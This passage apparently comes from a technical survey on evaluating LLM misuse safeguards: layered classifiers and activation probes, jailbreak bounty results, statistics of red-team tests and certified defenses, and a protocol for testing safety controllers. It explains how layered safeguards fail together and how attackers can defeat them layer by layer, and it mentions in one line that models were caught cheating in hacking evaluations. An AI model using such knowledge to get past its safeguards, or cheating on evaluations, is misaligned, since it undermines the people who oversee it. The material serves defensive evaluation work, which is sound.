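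A probe that scores every token could easily raise false alarms, so training averages its scores over 16 tokens. It also gives the most weight to the points with the highest harm scores. Without this weighting, the probe would learn to flag harmless openings because some of them led to harmful answers.

If the probe's score passes a threshold, which happened for about 5.5% of traffic, an external classifier also reads the conversation. The system then combines the two scores, before the sigmoid is applied:

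final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

Suppose the system blocks any final score of 1 or more. If the probe gives 3 and the classifier gives −1, the final score is 1.2 and the system blocks the answer. If the classifier gives −2 instead, the final score is 0.75 and the system lets the answer continue. A low score from one layer can cancel an alarm from the other, which can't happen when each layer can block an answer on its own. But a false alarm from one layer is also less likely to block a harmless request.

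On about 7,000 conversations from earlier attack tests, the probe's rankings matched the external classifier's less closely than two external classifiers' rankings matched each other. Combining the probe with the small external classifier also gave the lowest attack success rate on these conversations, even though all the classifiers were trained on similar data. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the probe uses signals the others don't.

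This is good evidence that the two layers complement each other on known attacks. It is weaker evidence about new attacks, because the conversations were static and the rankings cover every conversation, not just those that both layers missed.

### What the bounty hunters found

Anthropic offered rewards of up to $25,000 to $35,000 for ways around each version. It gave participants eight forbidden questions and counted a high-risk vulnerability if one method got useful answers to more than five of them. An answer counted if it had at least half the detail that an unprotected model would give. The table shows computing cost relative to the older version:

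| Version | Attack queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Queries per vulnerability | Relative cost | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 53,000 | 100% | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 113,000 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 569,000 | 5 | 114,000 | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Probe and classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 198,000 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

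The final version uses about a fortieth as much compute as the exchange classifier, although some of the reduction came from newer models and better software. Its refusal rate comes from a month-long trial alongside the existing system on real traffic.

The evidence on robustness is less certain. The difference between one vulnerability and two or five is too small to establish a ranking. The versions also protected different models, and Anthropic changed the reward rules and four of the questions before testing the last two. The improvement over the older version, which had 13 vulnerabilities, is more convincing. Four of those 13 got the model to answer all eight questions, and they took an average of 27 hours to find. The exchange classifier had one such vulnerability, which took 100 hours to find.

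No bounty participant found a method for getting answers to all eight questions from either of the last two versions. According to a footnote, however, experts outside the bounty program found universal jailbreaks (methods that work across most forbidden questions) for the two-stage cascade. They needed substantial effort and automated tools. The bounty result therefore shows only what its participants achieved under its rules.

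Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* report that in October 2026 the company met its goal of building an internal method at least as good at finding jailbreaks as all its bounty participants combined. It compared an automated system with bounties run from April to September on its biological weapons classifiers.

Outside researchers have also tested layered and deployed safeguards. In *STACK*, McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2026) report that an attack designed for a layered pipeline succeeded 71% of the time on a set of requests where earlier attacks had a 0% success rate. In February 2026, another team reported automated attacks that succeeded against classifiers in commercial use, including Constitutional Classifiers.

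### What makes layers fail together

The difficulty of the request explains much of the overlap in the layers' failures. Yang attributes between 32% and 62% of the judges' excess shared failures to difficulty, depending on how it is measured. Alotaibi and Ahmed found that models answered some forbidden requests much more readily than others, whichever safeguard was used. Accounting for these differences between requests removed 71% of the correlation between the six weaker safeguards on Vicuna, but only 34% on Llama 2. An operator can't remove this cause by choosing layers that look different, because it depends partly on the request and on how readily the model answers it.

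Similar training is another likely cause. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites research on many pairs of models, which found that more capable models made more correlated errors. Large language models learn from much of the same text, which could explain why judges from different companies overlapped so much in Yang's test. But Yang's data can't separate the effect of similar training from that of difficult cases. Layers that share training data can also still differ, as the probe and the external classifier show.

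A single error can cause every layer that runs on the same software to fail. Cunningham and colleagues found during development that bugs in the surrounding infrastructure could work as jailbreaks. Testing each classifier separately would miss such a bug, so they recommend testing the system end to end.

A system can also weaken its layers by revealing which one blocked a request. A combination lock with three ten-digit dials has 1,000 possible settings, but if each dial clicks at the right digit, a thief needs at most 30 tries. Similarly, an attacker who knows which layer blocked a request may be able to defeat the layers one at a time. An operator can limit this by giving the same response after the same delay, whichever layer blocks the request. The experiments described here don't measure how much this feedback helps attackers, so the case for hiding it rests mainly on the arithmetic.

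### What keeps them apart

The best evidence for separation comes from layers that work in different ways or use different information. Pattern-matching rules complemented language models in Yang's test, and a probe on activations complemented a classifier that reads text. But a different mechanism is not enough by itself. One of Alotaibi and Ahmed's safeguards used simple text statistics and no model, yet it blocked none of the attacks optimized against it and so added no protection against them.

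An operator can also add a layer for a specific weakness. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, reports that a new classifier blocks one jailbreak technique in over 99% of cases. The technique had led the US government to impose export controls on the models. The figure shows that Anthropic fixed a known weakness, but it doesn't measure how well the classifier handles an attack designed to avoid it.

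Layers can also act at different times. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia et al., 2026) describes a layer in which Claude assesses each conversation right after responding. At a false positive rate of 1%, this layer flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier considered potentially harmful, and 94% of the most serious ones. Since June 2026 it has also revealed large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had missed, which is direct evidence that it adds to them.

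Self-assessment may fail because the model judging the conversation is the same one the attacker has just persuaded to answer. It also comes too late to stop that answer. But if an attacker needs hundreds of attempts, the model can assess each conversation, and the operator may be able to close the account before an attempt succeeds.

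## What a finite test can and cannot show

After 198,000 queries, participants in Anthropic's bounty program had found one high-risk vulnerability in the final version of the Constitutional Classifiers. How much this result shows depends on what the company wants to claim. Developers use "robust" to mean at least four different things, and good evidence for one can be nearly useless as evidence for another.

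### Four claims that share a name

| Claim | Evidence it needs | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| The failure rate on a defined pool of prompts is low | A random sample from that pool and a reliable grader | More failures than the claimed rate can plausibly produce |
| Certain named attacks fail | Competent runs of those attacks against the whole system | A success by one of those attacks |
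| Any attacker within a stated budget fails | Repeated attempts by strong attackers who know the defense and use the full budget | One success within the budget |
| Every input in a stated class is safe | A proof that applies to the system as deployed | One unsafe input in the class |

CSTI's detection rates of 92% to 96% come from tests on a pool of published prompts, and BarrierSteer's attack success rate (ASR) of 1.6% on Llama 2 comes from tests against one named attack. Bounty programs come closest to testing what an attacker can do with a given budget, and certificates for image classifiers are proofs about a class of inputs. Developers' usual mistake is to test a pool of prompts or a named attack and then write as if no attacker could succeed.

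*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) argues that without a threat model, claims about a defense are often untestable or trivially false. A threat model also protects developers. If they claim that a defense withstands changes up to a certain size, a larger change that fools it is worth knowing about but doesn't refute the claim.

Robustness has been called a "negative goal" because the developer has to show that no attack works. Random testing is poorly suited to this. If a system fails one time in a billion, a million random tests have about a 0.1% chance of finding a failure. An attacker who searches for the failure may find it much sooner.

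### When a failed attack is good evidence

One verified successful attack within the threat model refutes a claim that no attacker can succeed. A failed attack is harder to interpret, because the failure could reflect a strong defense or a weak attack.

A successful attack doesn't refute every kind of claim, though. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) points out that finding an input that causes a failure doesn't establish how often failures occur. If a developer claims a failure rate of 0.5% and a critic suspects 1%, the developer should expect 2.6 failures in 520 independent prompts and the critic 5.2. Finding exactly one failure would support the developer's claim, because that result is almost seven times as likely at 0.5% as at 1%.

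Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, measures the value of a failed attack by comparing how often the same attack would beat an unacceptably weak system and an acceptable one. In this invented example, an evaluator starts out thinking that a defense is equally likely to be weak or acceptable, and then one attack campaign against it fails:

| Campaign beats weak defenses | Campaign beats acceptable defenses | Chance that this defense is weak, after the failure |
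|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 10% |
| 90% | 85% | 40% |
| 5% | 1% | 49% |

An attack can't separate good defenses from bad ones if it beats almost all of them, or if it beats so few that it would probably fail even against a bad one. A high attack success rate against other defenses is therefore not enough to make an attack a good test. To estimate an attack's success rates, the evaluator needs a positive control, a system already known to be vulnerable. Kaur notes that laboratories routinely build such systems but almost never report how often their attacks succeed on them.

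Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, planted a weakness in defended image classifiers as a positive control. They kept each classifier's internal layers but replaced the last one with a layer trained to mislabel at least one picture within the allowed distance. Then they reran the developer's attack. If the attack misses an adversarial example known to exist, its results can't support a claim that the original classifier has none.

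The attacks in 11 of 13 published evaluations failed this test. Other researchers had already broken nine of those 11 defenses, and Zimmermann and colleagues broke the remaining two.

Defenses with a detector need an extra test, because an attack that ignores the detector can still pass the standard test if the detector rarely fires. Zimmermann and colleagues therefore add a reversed test, in which the attack must find an image that the detector flags. An evaluator could test attacks on a safety gate in a similar way. Passing these tests is necessary but not sufficient to show that an attack is strong enough, since a planted weakness may be easier to find than a real one.

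### No successes in 300 trials

Suppose an evaluator draws 300 prompts at random from a large pool and none of them produces a forbidden answer. If the true failure rate were p, the chance of this result would be (1 − p)^300. Setting that chance to 5% gives the exact upper limit at 95% confidence, which *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* gives in general form for n trials:

upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

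For 300 trials the limit is 0.99%. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* gives a shortcut, the "rule of three", which divides 3 by the number of trials and gets 1%. The table shows how quickly the required number of trials grows, and how often an attacker would succeed by drawing 300 prompts from the same pool:

| Failure rate to rule out | Trials needed, with no failures | Chance of at least one success in 300 attempts at that rate |
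|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 95% |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 26% |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 3% |
| 0.001% | 299,572 | 0.3% |

A 1% limit therefore provides little assurance against a persistent attacker. To be 95% confident that an attacker with 300 attempts has at most a 5% chance of success, the evaluator needs about 17,500 trials without a failure, or about 58 per attempt.

A count of zero also depends on how well the test detects successful attacks. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers of drug trials to ask how thorough the methods for detecting harm were. If an automatic grader recognizes only half of the successful attacks, finding none in 300 attempts limits the true success rate to about 2%.

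Many benchmarks contain groups of similar prompts, which carry less information than the same number of unrelated ones. For groups of size m with correlation ρ between their results, Kaur uses a standard approximation:

effective number of trials = n / [1 + (m − 1) × ρ]

With groups of ten and a correlation of 0.1 within each group, 300 prompts provide about as much information as 158 independent ones, and the upper limit rises to 1.9%. The result also depends on whether prompts or answers are counted. In its model card for Claude 2, Anthropic reported that four of 328 prompts had produced an answer judged more harmful than a standard refusal, but it had sampled five answers per prompt. Kaur calculates a 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for prompts. Nobody can calculate the rate for answers, which are what users receive, because the card doesn't give the number of harmful answers.

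The limit that a test puts on the failure rate applies only to inputs drawn in the same way as the test inputs. A defense could fail on every prompt of a kind that makes up a millionth of the test pool, and an attacker could send only prompts of that kind. Kaur concludes that a test with no failures on one distribution puts no limit on the failure rate under another without an assumption that links the two. For example, WARD-2B scored perfectly on one set of pop-ups but not on another.

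### Comparing the four bounty results

The Constitutional Classifiers' bounties produced a few successes each. For such counts, an exact 95% Poisson interval leaves out a rate if it would give a count at least as high as the observed one, or at least as low, less than 2.5% of the time. These are the results if every query is an independent trial, with rates per thousand queries:

| Version | Vulnerabilities | Queries | Rate | 95% interval |
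|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.019 | 0.010 to 0.032 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.009 | 0.001 to 0.032 |
| Two-stage cascade | 5 | 569,000 | 0.009 | 0.003 to 0.021 |
| Probe and classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 0.005 | 0.0001 to 0.028 |

All four intervals overlap, and a single rate of 0.015 would fit every count. Cunningham and colleagues describe the final version as the most robust of the four by this measure. It does have the best point estimate, but that could easily be luck.

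Two rates can differ even when their intervals overlap, so it is better to compare the rates directly. If the oldest and newest versions were equally vulnerable, a difference at least this large in the newest version's favor would occur by chance about 15% of the time. Pooling the three newer versions, which had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, lowers that figure to about 4.5%. This is some evidence that the newer designs are less vulnerable than the old one.

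The intervals are also too optimistic, because queries in a bounty program are not independent. Participants revise each query after seeing the result of the last one. A vulnerability counted only if one method worked on most of the questions, so most queries were steps toward a method rather than separate chances to succeed.

*Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) describes the same problem in automated searches for software bugs. When earlier results guide later inputs, the chance of finding a vulnerability should rise as the search goes on, and the usual statistics for independent tests no longer apply. Kaur would count an expert's hundred linked attempts as one trial. If the 198,000 queries had come from 50 people working separately and one had succeeded, the success rate per person would be 2%, with an interval from 0.05% to 10.6%.

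The meaning of a query also changed between campaigns. Before testing the two-stage cascade, Anthropic began giving participants sample questions with grading criteria, which improved their submissions and may have made each later query more dangerous. Cunningham and colleagues also counted only queries from users whose requests the classifiers refused more than 5% of the time, to exclude people using the access for other purposes. The denominator therefore depends on the classifier under test and could omit queries from a skilled attacker who rarely triggers a refusal. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that many published comparisons of ASR have similar problems.

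The bounty participant who found the final version's only high-risk vulnerability needed 30 hours, so Anthropic can't claim that this version resists every attacker who has 30 hours.

### Testing a budget

To test a claim about what attackers can do with a given budget, an evaluator has to count each full campaign as one trial. If 20 teams work independently with the full budget and all fail, the 95% upper limit on the success rate of similar teams is still 14%. Lowering it to 1% would take 299 teams, all failing. Few developers could afford that many, so most of the evidence has to come from the attackers' strength rather than their number.

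An evaluator can learn more from the same campaigns by recording when each success occurs. *Helpful to a Fault* (2026) uses the Kaplan–Meier estimator, a method from medical statistics, to estimate the share of targets still unbroken after each number of attempts. Suppose an evaluator attacks ten targets. Two are broken on attempt 5, three campaigns stop at attempt 10 without success, and one of the remaining five targets is broken on attempt 20. The estimated share still unbroken is then 8/10 × 4/5, or 64%. The method treats the three stopped campaigns as unfinished, rather than discarding them or assuming they would never have succeeded.

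How far such results extend depends on whether an attacker keeps its progress after a failure. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) study AI agents that must complete several steps in order. In one example, the agent fails all ten tests on each of four steps. If every failure sends it back to the start, the evaluator can be 97.5% confident that the agent has at most a 1% chance of finishing within 169 attempts. If the agent keeps its progress, the same test results support that bound for only 10 attempts.

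An attacker who can tell which safety layer blocked a request keeps some progress, so a long list of failed attempts is much less reassuring. The calculation also assumes that no step is easier in real use than in the test, and Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues note that the test doesn't check this.

### What a proof covers

A proof can rule out attacks that nobody has tried, but only within a stated class of inputs. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a survey of certified image classifiers, describes two main approaches. Randomized smoothing adds noise to many copies of a picture and takes a majority vote of the classifier's labels. The more decisive the vote, the larger the change that provably can't alter the label. The certificate has a small chance of being wrong, usually below 0.1% according to *LipNeXt* (2026), and each picture requires thousands to tens of thousands of runs. Lipschitz-bounded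 networks limit how fast the output can change with the input, which gives certificates without that chance of error.

The certified changes are small. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports that one smoothing method had a certified accuracy of 69.8% on CIFAR-10 for changes that add up to at most 0.5, with each color value on a scale from 0 to 1, and 29.2% for changes that add up to at most 3. Each CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 color values, so the limit of 8/255 per value used in many of the attacks on image classifiers allows a total change of about 96.

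For text, researchers have mostly certified defenses against additions to a prompt. Erase-and-check, the method in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (2023), removes tokens and runs a safety filter on each shortened version. If an attacker has added up to 20 tokens to the end of a harmful prompt, one of the 20 shortened versions is the original prompt, and the filter catches it as reliably as it would without the addition. The guarantee doesn't cover a reworded request. The method also becomes impractical if the added tokens can be anywhere, since there are over 75 million ways to remove five tokens from a prompt of 100. Checking more versions leads the filter to block more harmless prompts.

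SmoothLLM changes random characters in several copies of the prompt and takes a majority vote on whether the answers are harmful. Its original guarantee assumes that the attacker's added text stops working once enough of its characters change. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) replaces that assumption with a weaker one about how likely the text is to stop working. Both are assumptions about the attack, and a fluent request that survives a few typos may not satisfy either. The vote also needs enough copies, and *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026) calculates that with fewer than six, even a unanimous vote can't establish a majority at the usual 95% confidence level.

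In *Beyond Red-Teaming*, Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026) tried to prove that classifiers catch a whole region of harmful content. Harmful text has no natural boundary that a proof could use, so they worked with the classifiers' activations. They ran 10,000 toxic texts through three classifiers, drew boxes around the activations just before the last layer, and calculated the lowest risk score in each box. All three classifiers had scored well in ordinary tests, but in every arrangement of boxes, some points scored below the threshold.

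A failed proof doesn't show that any actual text gets through. If one activation ranges from 1 to 3 across toxic texts and another ranges from 0 to 4, the box built from those ranges includes the point where they are 1 and 4, even if no text produces that combination. Kezins and colleagues rotated the boxes to fit the data better, but they couldn't turn the failing points back into text. Even a successful proof would have covered just the last layer, and a single box for the largest classifier contained only 23% of the toxic texts held back for testing.

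A proof about one component may also fail for the whole system, as the false certificates from cascades of sound classifiers showed.

### A theorem about outside filters

Mathematics can also show that a guarantee is impossible. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, prove that some language models can't be protected by a fast filter on the prompt. They published the final version as *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2026). The theorem makes four main assumptions:

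- Time-lock puzzles exist. These are messages that a sender can lock quickly but that nobody can open without a set amount of computing time.
- The filter runs much faster than the model.
- The filter has no access to the model's weights, although its developers may query the model while training it.
- There are many different harmless prompts, and the filter must accept nearly all of them.

Under these assumptions, there is a model for which someone can efficiently write prompts that produce harmful output and that no such filter can tell apart from harmless prompts.

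The theorem shows only that such a model exists. In the 2025 version, Ball and colleagues concede that their model may behave in a contrived way, but argue that weaknesses that look artificial in theory have led to real losses, such as the theft of over $60 million from Ethereum smart contracts in 2016. In the final version, they add that an outside body's filter would have to work for every model, so one exception is enough. This is a good argument against a universal guarantee, but it is weaker when an operator builds a filter for one known model and tests the two together.

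A second theorem covers filters that read the model's answer, even if they run longer than the model. It applies only when harm is hard to judge from the answer, as with a business plan whose damage appears only later. Ball and colleagues acknowledge that output filters are trivial to build where harm is easy to recognize.

The prompt theorem doesn't rule out filters that use about as much computation as the model, although Ball and colleagues then ask how anyone would align the filter. The theorem also doesn't apply to checks that read the model's activations, such as the probe in the newest Constitutional Classifiers, but that isn't evidence that the probe resists attack. It doesn't predict how often an ordinary filter will fail, either. An outside filter can still stop most attacks on a particular model, but the operator has to test it to find out whether it does.

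## An evaluation protocol for systems with safety controllers

An operator who tests a safety controller has to choose the attacks, the comparison and the judge, and a poor choice of any of them can make the controller look better than it is. In February 2025, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published general guidance, *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, which advises developers to state what their safeguards must achieve, describe those safeguards, gather evidence, plan regular reassessments and then decide whether the evidence is good enough. The failures of earlier defenses suggest ten more specific steps for controllers.

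To illustrate the steps, suppose a company adds a controller to an image generator that already has a baseline safeguard. On a published collection of adversarial prompts, the attack success rate (ASR) with the controller is 17%. The company wants to know how much protection the controller adds.

### Step 1: State the claim, the attacker and the harm

AISI suggests turning each policy into a requirement. For example, a rule against using the model for malicious hacking becomes a requirement that the safeguards prevent it. The developer also states which attackers it considers and what it assumes about them. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) does this for a hypothetical developer. The attacker is a novice with little relevant experience and less than $30,000, who spends more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm. The developer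 also sets a harm threshold, such as a limit on the expected number of additional deaths per year caused by the AI assistant.

The company in the invented case makes the narrower claim that its controller lowers the ASR by at least 10 percentage points against an attacker who knows how the controller works and makes up to 200 attempts per request. Writing this claim down before testing stops the company from later picking whichever attacker gives the best figure.

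### Step 2: Give evaluators the code and the scores

Better access partly makes up for evaluators having only weeks when attackers may have years. According to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the company gave British and American government testers its classifiers' scores, design details, and versions of the model ranging from unprotected to fully protected. The testers could develop an attack on an unprotected model, then refine it against increasingly strong protection. OpenAI gave UK AISI the written reasoning of the models that monitor for misuse and switched off selected safeguards on request.

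To test a controller, evaluators need its risk score and the scheduler's decision at every step, the thresholds, control over the random numbers, and a way to turn each part on or off. They need the scores even if the claim being tested assumes an attacker who can't see them, because the scores show why an attack failed.

Evaluators are not guaranteed access to a model. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that AISI did not get Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release, when Anthropic could still have changed the safeguards.

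### Step 3: Attack the baseline just as hard

The evaluators choose 200 forbidden requests. They design one attack for the baseline safeguard alone and another for the baseline with the controller, and allow each attack up to 200 attempts per request.

| Test | Baseline alone | With the controller |
|---|---|---|
| Published prompts | not measured | 17% |
| Adaptive attack | 60% | 45% |

The company can credit the controller with a gain of only 15 points, which is the difference under equally strong attacks. Subtracting 17 from 60 would give 43 points, but that compares a strong attack on one system with a weak attack on another. To measure how much the controller helps against copied prompts, the company would have to run the published collection on the baseline too.

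This kind of comparison is how Croce and colleagues showed that some test-time defenses added nothing.

Using the same requests for both tests makes the comparison more precise. Suppose the attacks succeed on 82 requests both with and without the controller, on 38 only without it and on 8 only with it. A 95% interval for the difference in success rates runs from about 9 to 21 points, so the company hasn't quite established its claim of at least 10. With the same pattern of results, it would need about 320 requests to establish it.

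The evaluators should also try the successful prompts for those 8 requests on the baseline alone. If they work there too, the first search missed them, and the controller's benefit is slightly larger than measured. If they don't, the controller may have made those requests easier for the attacker.

### Step 4: Test the parts, then the whole

Evaluators can test a risk estimator by measuring how far an attacker can lower its score and still get the forbidden image. For a gate under attack, they measure the share of harmful requests it still sends to the stronger check.

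To test the scheduler, evaluators can replace the estimator's scores with correct ones and attack again. If the attack success rate falls from 45% to 20%, a fifth of the attacks would succeed even with a perfect estimator, because the intervention comes too late or is too weak. The 25-point drop is only a rough measure of the estimator's errors, because the parts of a controller can depend on one another, as the five stages of Decoupled Safety Control (DSC) do.

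Evaluators can support a claim about the whole system only by attacking it as a whole, because testing each layer separately misses interactions between layers and bugs like those in the software around the Constitutional Classifiers.

### Step 5: Use strong attacks and check their strength

Croce and colleagues make six recommendations for testing defenses that adapt to each input:

- Try attacks made for the undefended model, including attempts that failed against it.
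- Use several black-box attacks to check that the defended model is more robust than the undefended one.
- Attack the complete defense with white-box access where possible.
- If gradients fail, approximate the troublesome part (BPDA), and try more than one approximation.
- If the defense is random, average over many draws, or fix the random numbers.
- Design attacks for the specific defense, and expect them to do better than generic ones.

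Re-tests by Croce and colleagues show why these measures matter. The anti-adversary defense's developers had run a black-box attack that left accuracy at 86.0% with and without the defense. Accuracy on unaltered pictures was 88.0%, so the attack had barely worked. To attack SOAP, which purifies a picture in several steps, Croce and colleagues averaged the gradients from the picture's intermediate versions instead of using only the gradient from the last version. When they fixed the random numbers in the natural supervision defense, accuracy under attack fell from 58.4% to 56.4%, so randomness accounted for only about two points of that accuracy.

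The last recommendation lets evaluators check whether a specific attack does at least as well as a generic one. An attacker can always use the generic attack, so a specific attack that does worse probably contains a mistake. AID-purifier's developers designed an attack on the classifier and the purifier together, but it did no better than one that ignored the purifier, so they should have kept working on it. In the invented case, a generic attack succeeds on 38% of requests and the specific one on 45%. If the specific attack had succeeded on only 30%, the company could not have reported that figure as the ASR under adaptive attack. The safest rule is to count a request as broken if any attack succeeds.

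Even the best attack anyone has tried may be weak, so evaluators also need to test the attack. Zimmermann and colleagues do this by planting a weakness in an image classifier. They make randomly altered copies of each picture, some well inside the allowed distance and some at its edge, and train the classifier's last layer to label the two groups differently. The attack passes if it fools the classifier on at least 95% of the pictures.

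They also try random guessing with about as many attempts as the attack. If guessing works nearly as well, the weakness is too easy to find, and passing the test is weak evidence that the attack is good. If the weakness is too well hidden, even a good attack can fail. They therefore recommend starting with a hard test and making it easier until the attack finds nearly every weakness, then checking that guessing still does much worse.

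For one published defense, the developers' attack found the planted weakness only 4% of the time. Zimmermann and colleagues traced this to a coding error that let the classifier's behavior change during the attack. After they fixed the error and increased the attack from 20 steps to 75, the attack found every planted weakness. It also reduced the real defense's accuracy from 60.15% to 1% or less.

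The test can't detect every mistake. In another evaluation, the attack worked properly, but the developers had aimed it away from the classifier's own answer instead of the correct label, so on some pictures it corrected the classifier's errors. The attack still passed the test because the classifier with the planted weakness makes no errors on unaltered pictures.

Evaluators could retrain a copy of a safety controller's risk estimator to give low scores to forbidden requests written in one particular style. If the attack finds this gap for 96 of 100 requests, while random rewording finds it for 10, the attack is probably strong enough to be informative. If the attack finds it for only 40, the 45% measured on the real controller could be much too low.

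### Step 6: Plot success against effort

Clymer and colleagues have each tester produce a curve that shows how many requests they have fulfilled after each hour spent evading the safeguards. The company can do the same with attempts:

| Attempts per request | ASR, baseline alone | ASR, with the controller |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22% | 6% |
| 10 | 40% | 19% |
| 50 | 53% | 34% |
| 200 | 60% | 45% |

The attacker reaches 40% after 10 attempts without the controller and after roughly 100 with it. The controller therefore slows attackers considerably, which a single figure for 200 attempts doesn't show. But the gap is already shrinking, from 21 points to 15, so the company can't assume it would last for 2,000 attempts.

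The budget may need to grow as automated attackers improve. AISI has reported that the measured ability of AI agents changes when evaluators let the agents use more computing power.

### Step 7: Add human testers

Nasr and colleagues ran a competition in which human participants succeeded in scenarios where the automated search failed. Clymer and colleagues recommend hiring people with a record of getting past safeguards and paying them a bonus for success. These testers should own no shares in the developer, because a successful attack could delay a profitable release. They should also have every resource a real attacker would have, including money to buy jailbreaks on black markets.

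Anthropic finds that public bounties produce many varied reports, while specialist teams find subtler weaknesses that require deep technical knowledge. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats* reports that AISI and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre support bounties but warn that sorting and managing the reports can take significant effort.

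The human testers have to attack the baseline too. Suppose they get past the controller on 12 requests that the automated attack couldn't break, raising the ASR from 45% to 51%. If they don't get the same time to attack the baseline, the controller's measured benefit falls from 15 points to 9, which may be unfair because they might have raised the baseline's ASR as well.

### Step 8: Grade with a judge that is independent of the defense

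In Clymer and colleagues' example, the developer grades each answer from 0 to 1, where 1 means as helpful as an answer from the unprotected model. This keeps a vague or wrong answer from counting as a full success.

An automatic judge may make the same mistakes as the safeguard. Suppose the company's judge recognizes 95% of the forbidden pictures made with the baseline alone, but only 75% of those that got past the controller, because it learned from the same training images as the risk estimator. The company would measure 57% without the controller and 34% with it, and credit the controller with a 23-point reduction instead of the actual 15.

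The judge should therefore share neither a model nor training data with the controller. Human reviewers should also check a sample of the judge's decisions, including apparent failures, without knowing whether the controller was on. If an AI agent runs the attack, they should read its logs as well. In July 2026, AISI reported finding models cheating in all its evaluations of hacking ability.

### Step 9: Report false positives, cost and forced escalation

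*Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a report from the research organization GovAI, recommends publishing false positive rates on harmless prompts for each category of biological risk. It also recommends reporting results separately for each major way of offering a model, since the same model may have different safeguards on different platforms.

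The company has to measure false positives and the ASR at the same thresholds. Otherwise it could report few false alarms from a lenient setting and few successful attacks from a strict one. It should also compare the controller with a baseline tightened to cause as many false positives. Suppose the controller blocks or alters an extra 2% of harmless requests and has an ASR of 45%. If tightening the baseline to affect the same share of harmless requests lowered its ASR from 60% to 50%, the controller would be only 5 points better than this simpler alternative.

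Croce and colleagues urge developers to weigh any gain in robustness against the extra computation. For a controller with a gate, this means measuring the computation used on ordinary traffic and when someone tries to force escalation. The company should also overload the stronger check and record whether the system blocks the waiting requests or lets them through.

### Step 10: Retest after changes

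A new generator, a retrained estimator or a different threshold can invalidate the earlier results. Repeating the old attack after a fix isn't enough, because that attack isn't adapted to the fix. For a small change, retesting the affected part and running a short new attack on the whole system may be enough. A redesign requires the full protocol. Anthropic, for example, restructured its safeguards after government testers found a general method for evading them.

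Clymer and colleagues recommend that testing continue after release, because many more people can then look for weaknesses and share what they find. They also suggest not training the safeguards on the testers' attempts, except through the ordinary process for fixing discovered weaknesses. Otherwise the safeguards may become good at stopping only those testers.

### Deciding whether the evidence is good enough

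A 15-point gain doesn't tell the company whether its product is safe enough to release. AISI's last step is to combine the evidence into a justification and have outsiders review it. A safety case is a justification of this kind, a structured argument that a system is safe enough in a particular setting. Clymer and colleagues base theirs on an "uplift model", which estimates how much harm an AI assistant adds:

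expected harm = attempts per year × damage per success × average chance of success

They calculate this with and without the assistant and take the difference. Safeguards count as time the attacker loses. If certain requests take an attacker 30 days with an unprotected assistant and evading the safeguards takes another 30, the attacker makes only as much progress in 60 days as they would have made in 30 without the safeguards.

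Suppose attackers make ten serious attempts a year, and half give up after 30 days and half after 60. With an unprotected assistant, the chance of success is 0.5% after 15 days, 2% after 30 and 5% after 60. The average chance is therefore 3.5% per attempt, or 0.35 expected successes a year. If safeguards double the time every step takes, the average falls to 1.25%, or 0.125 expected successes a year. If attackers without an assistant would have 0.05 expected successes a year, the assistant adds 0.30 without safeguards and 0.075 with them. A developer that had set its limit at 0.1 added successes a year could release the protected version.

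The answer depends heavily on the inputs. If someone published a method that evaded the safeguards in minutes, the added risk would climb back toward 0.30. Clymer and colleagues simulated such a failure with example figures, and the risk took three months to cross their threshold, so a developer that could fix the weakness or restrict access within a month would have time to do so. They call their model a "toy model with highly uncertain parameters" and warn that the argument is hard to make when a few requests are enough to cause serious harm.

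Official guidance has since broadened. In October 2026, AISI published the technical practices it considers most urgent for developers of the most advanced AI.

### Do bans and rate limits count?

Closing accounts after repeated suspicious requests makes attacks slower and riskier. AISI counts access safeguards, its term for measures that keep attackers out of a system, as part of the protection. The GovAI report notes that current evaluations largely leave out access controls and monitoring after release.

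Account bans should count toward a claim about the whole service, but not toward a claim about the controller. Clymer and colleagues test bans separately because testers who keep losing their accounts would spend less time looking for weaknesses. When the system would have banned a tester during the main evaluation, it only notifies them and adds a time penalty. A second team works out how long the penalty should be by trying to get new accounts.

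Suppose the company closes an account after 20 blocked requests, and getting a new one takes 3 hours. An attacker whose first 99 attempts are all blocked loses four accounts and 12 hours before succeeding on the 100th, while one who succeeds on the 10th attempt is never banned. Bans therefore add most to a safeguard that already forces attackers to make many attempts.

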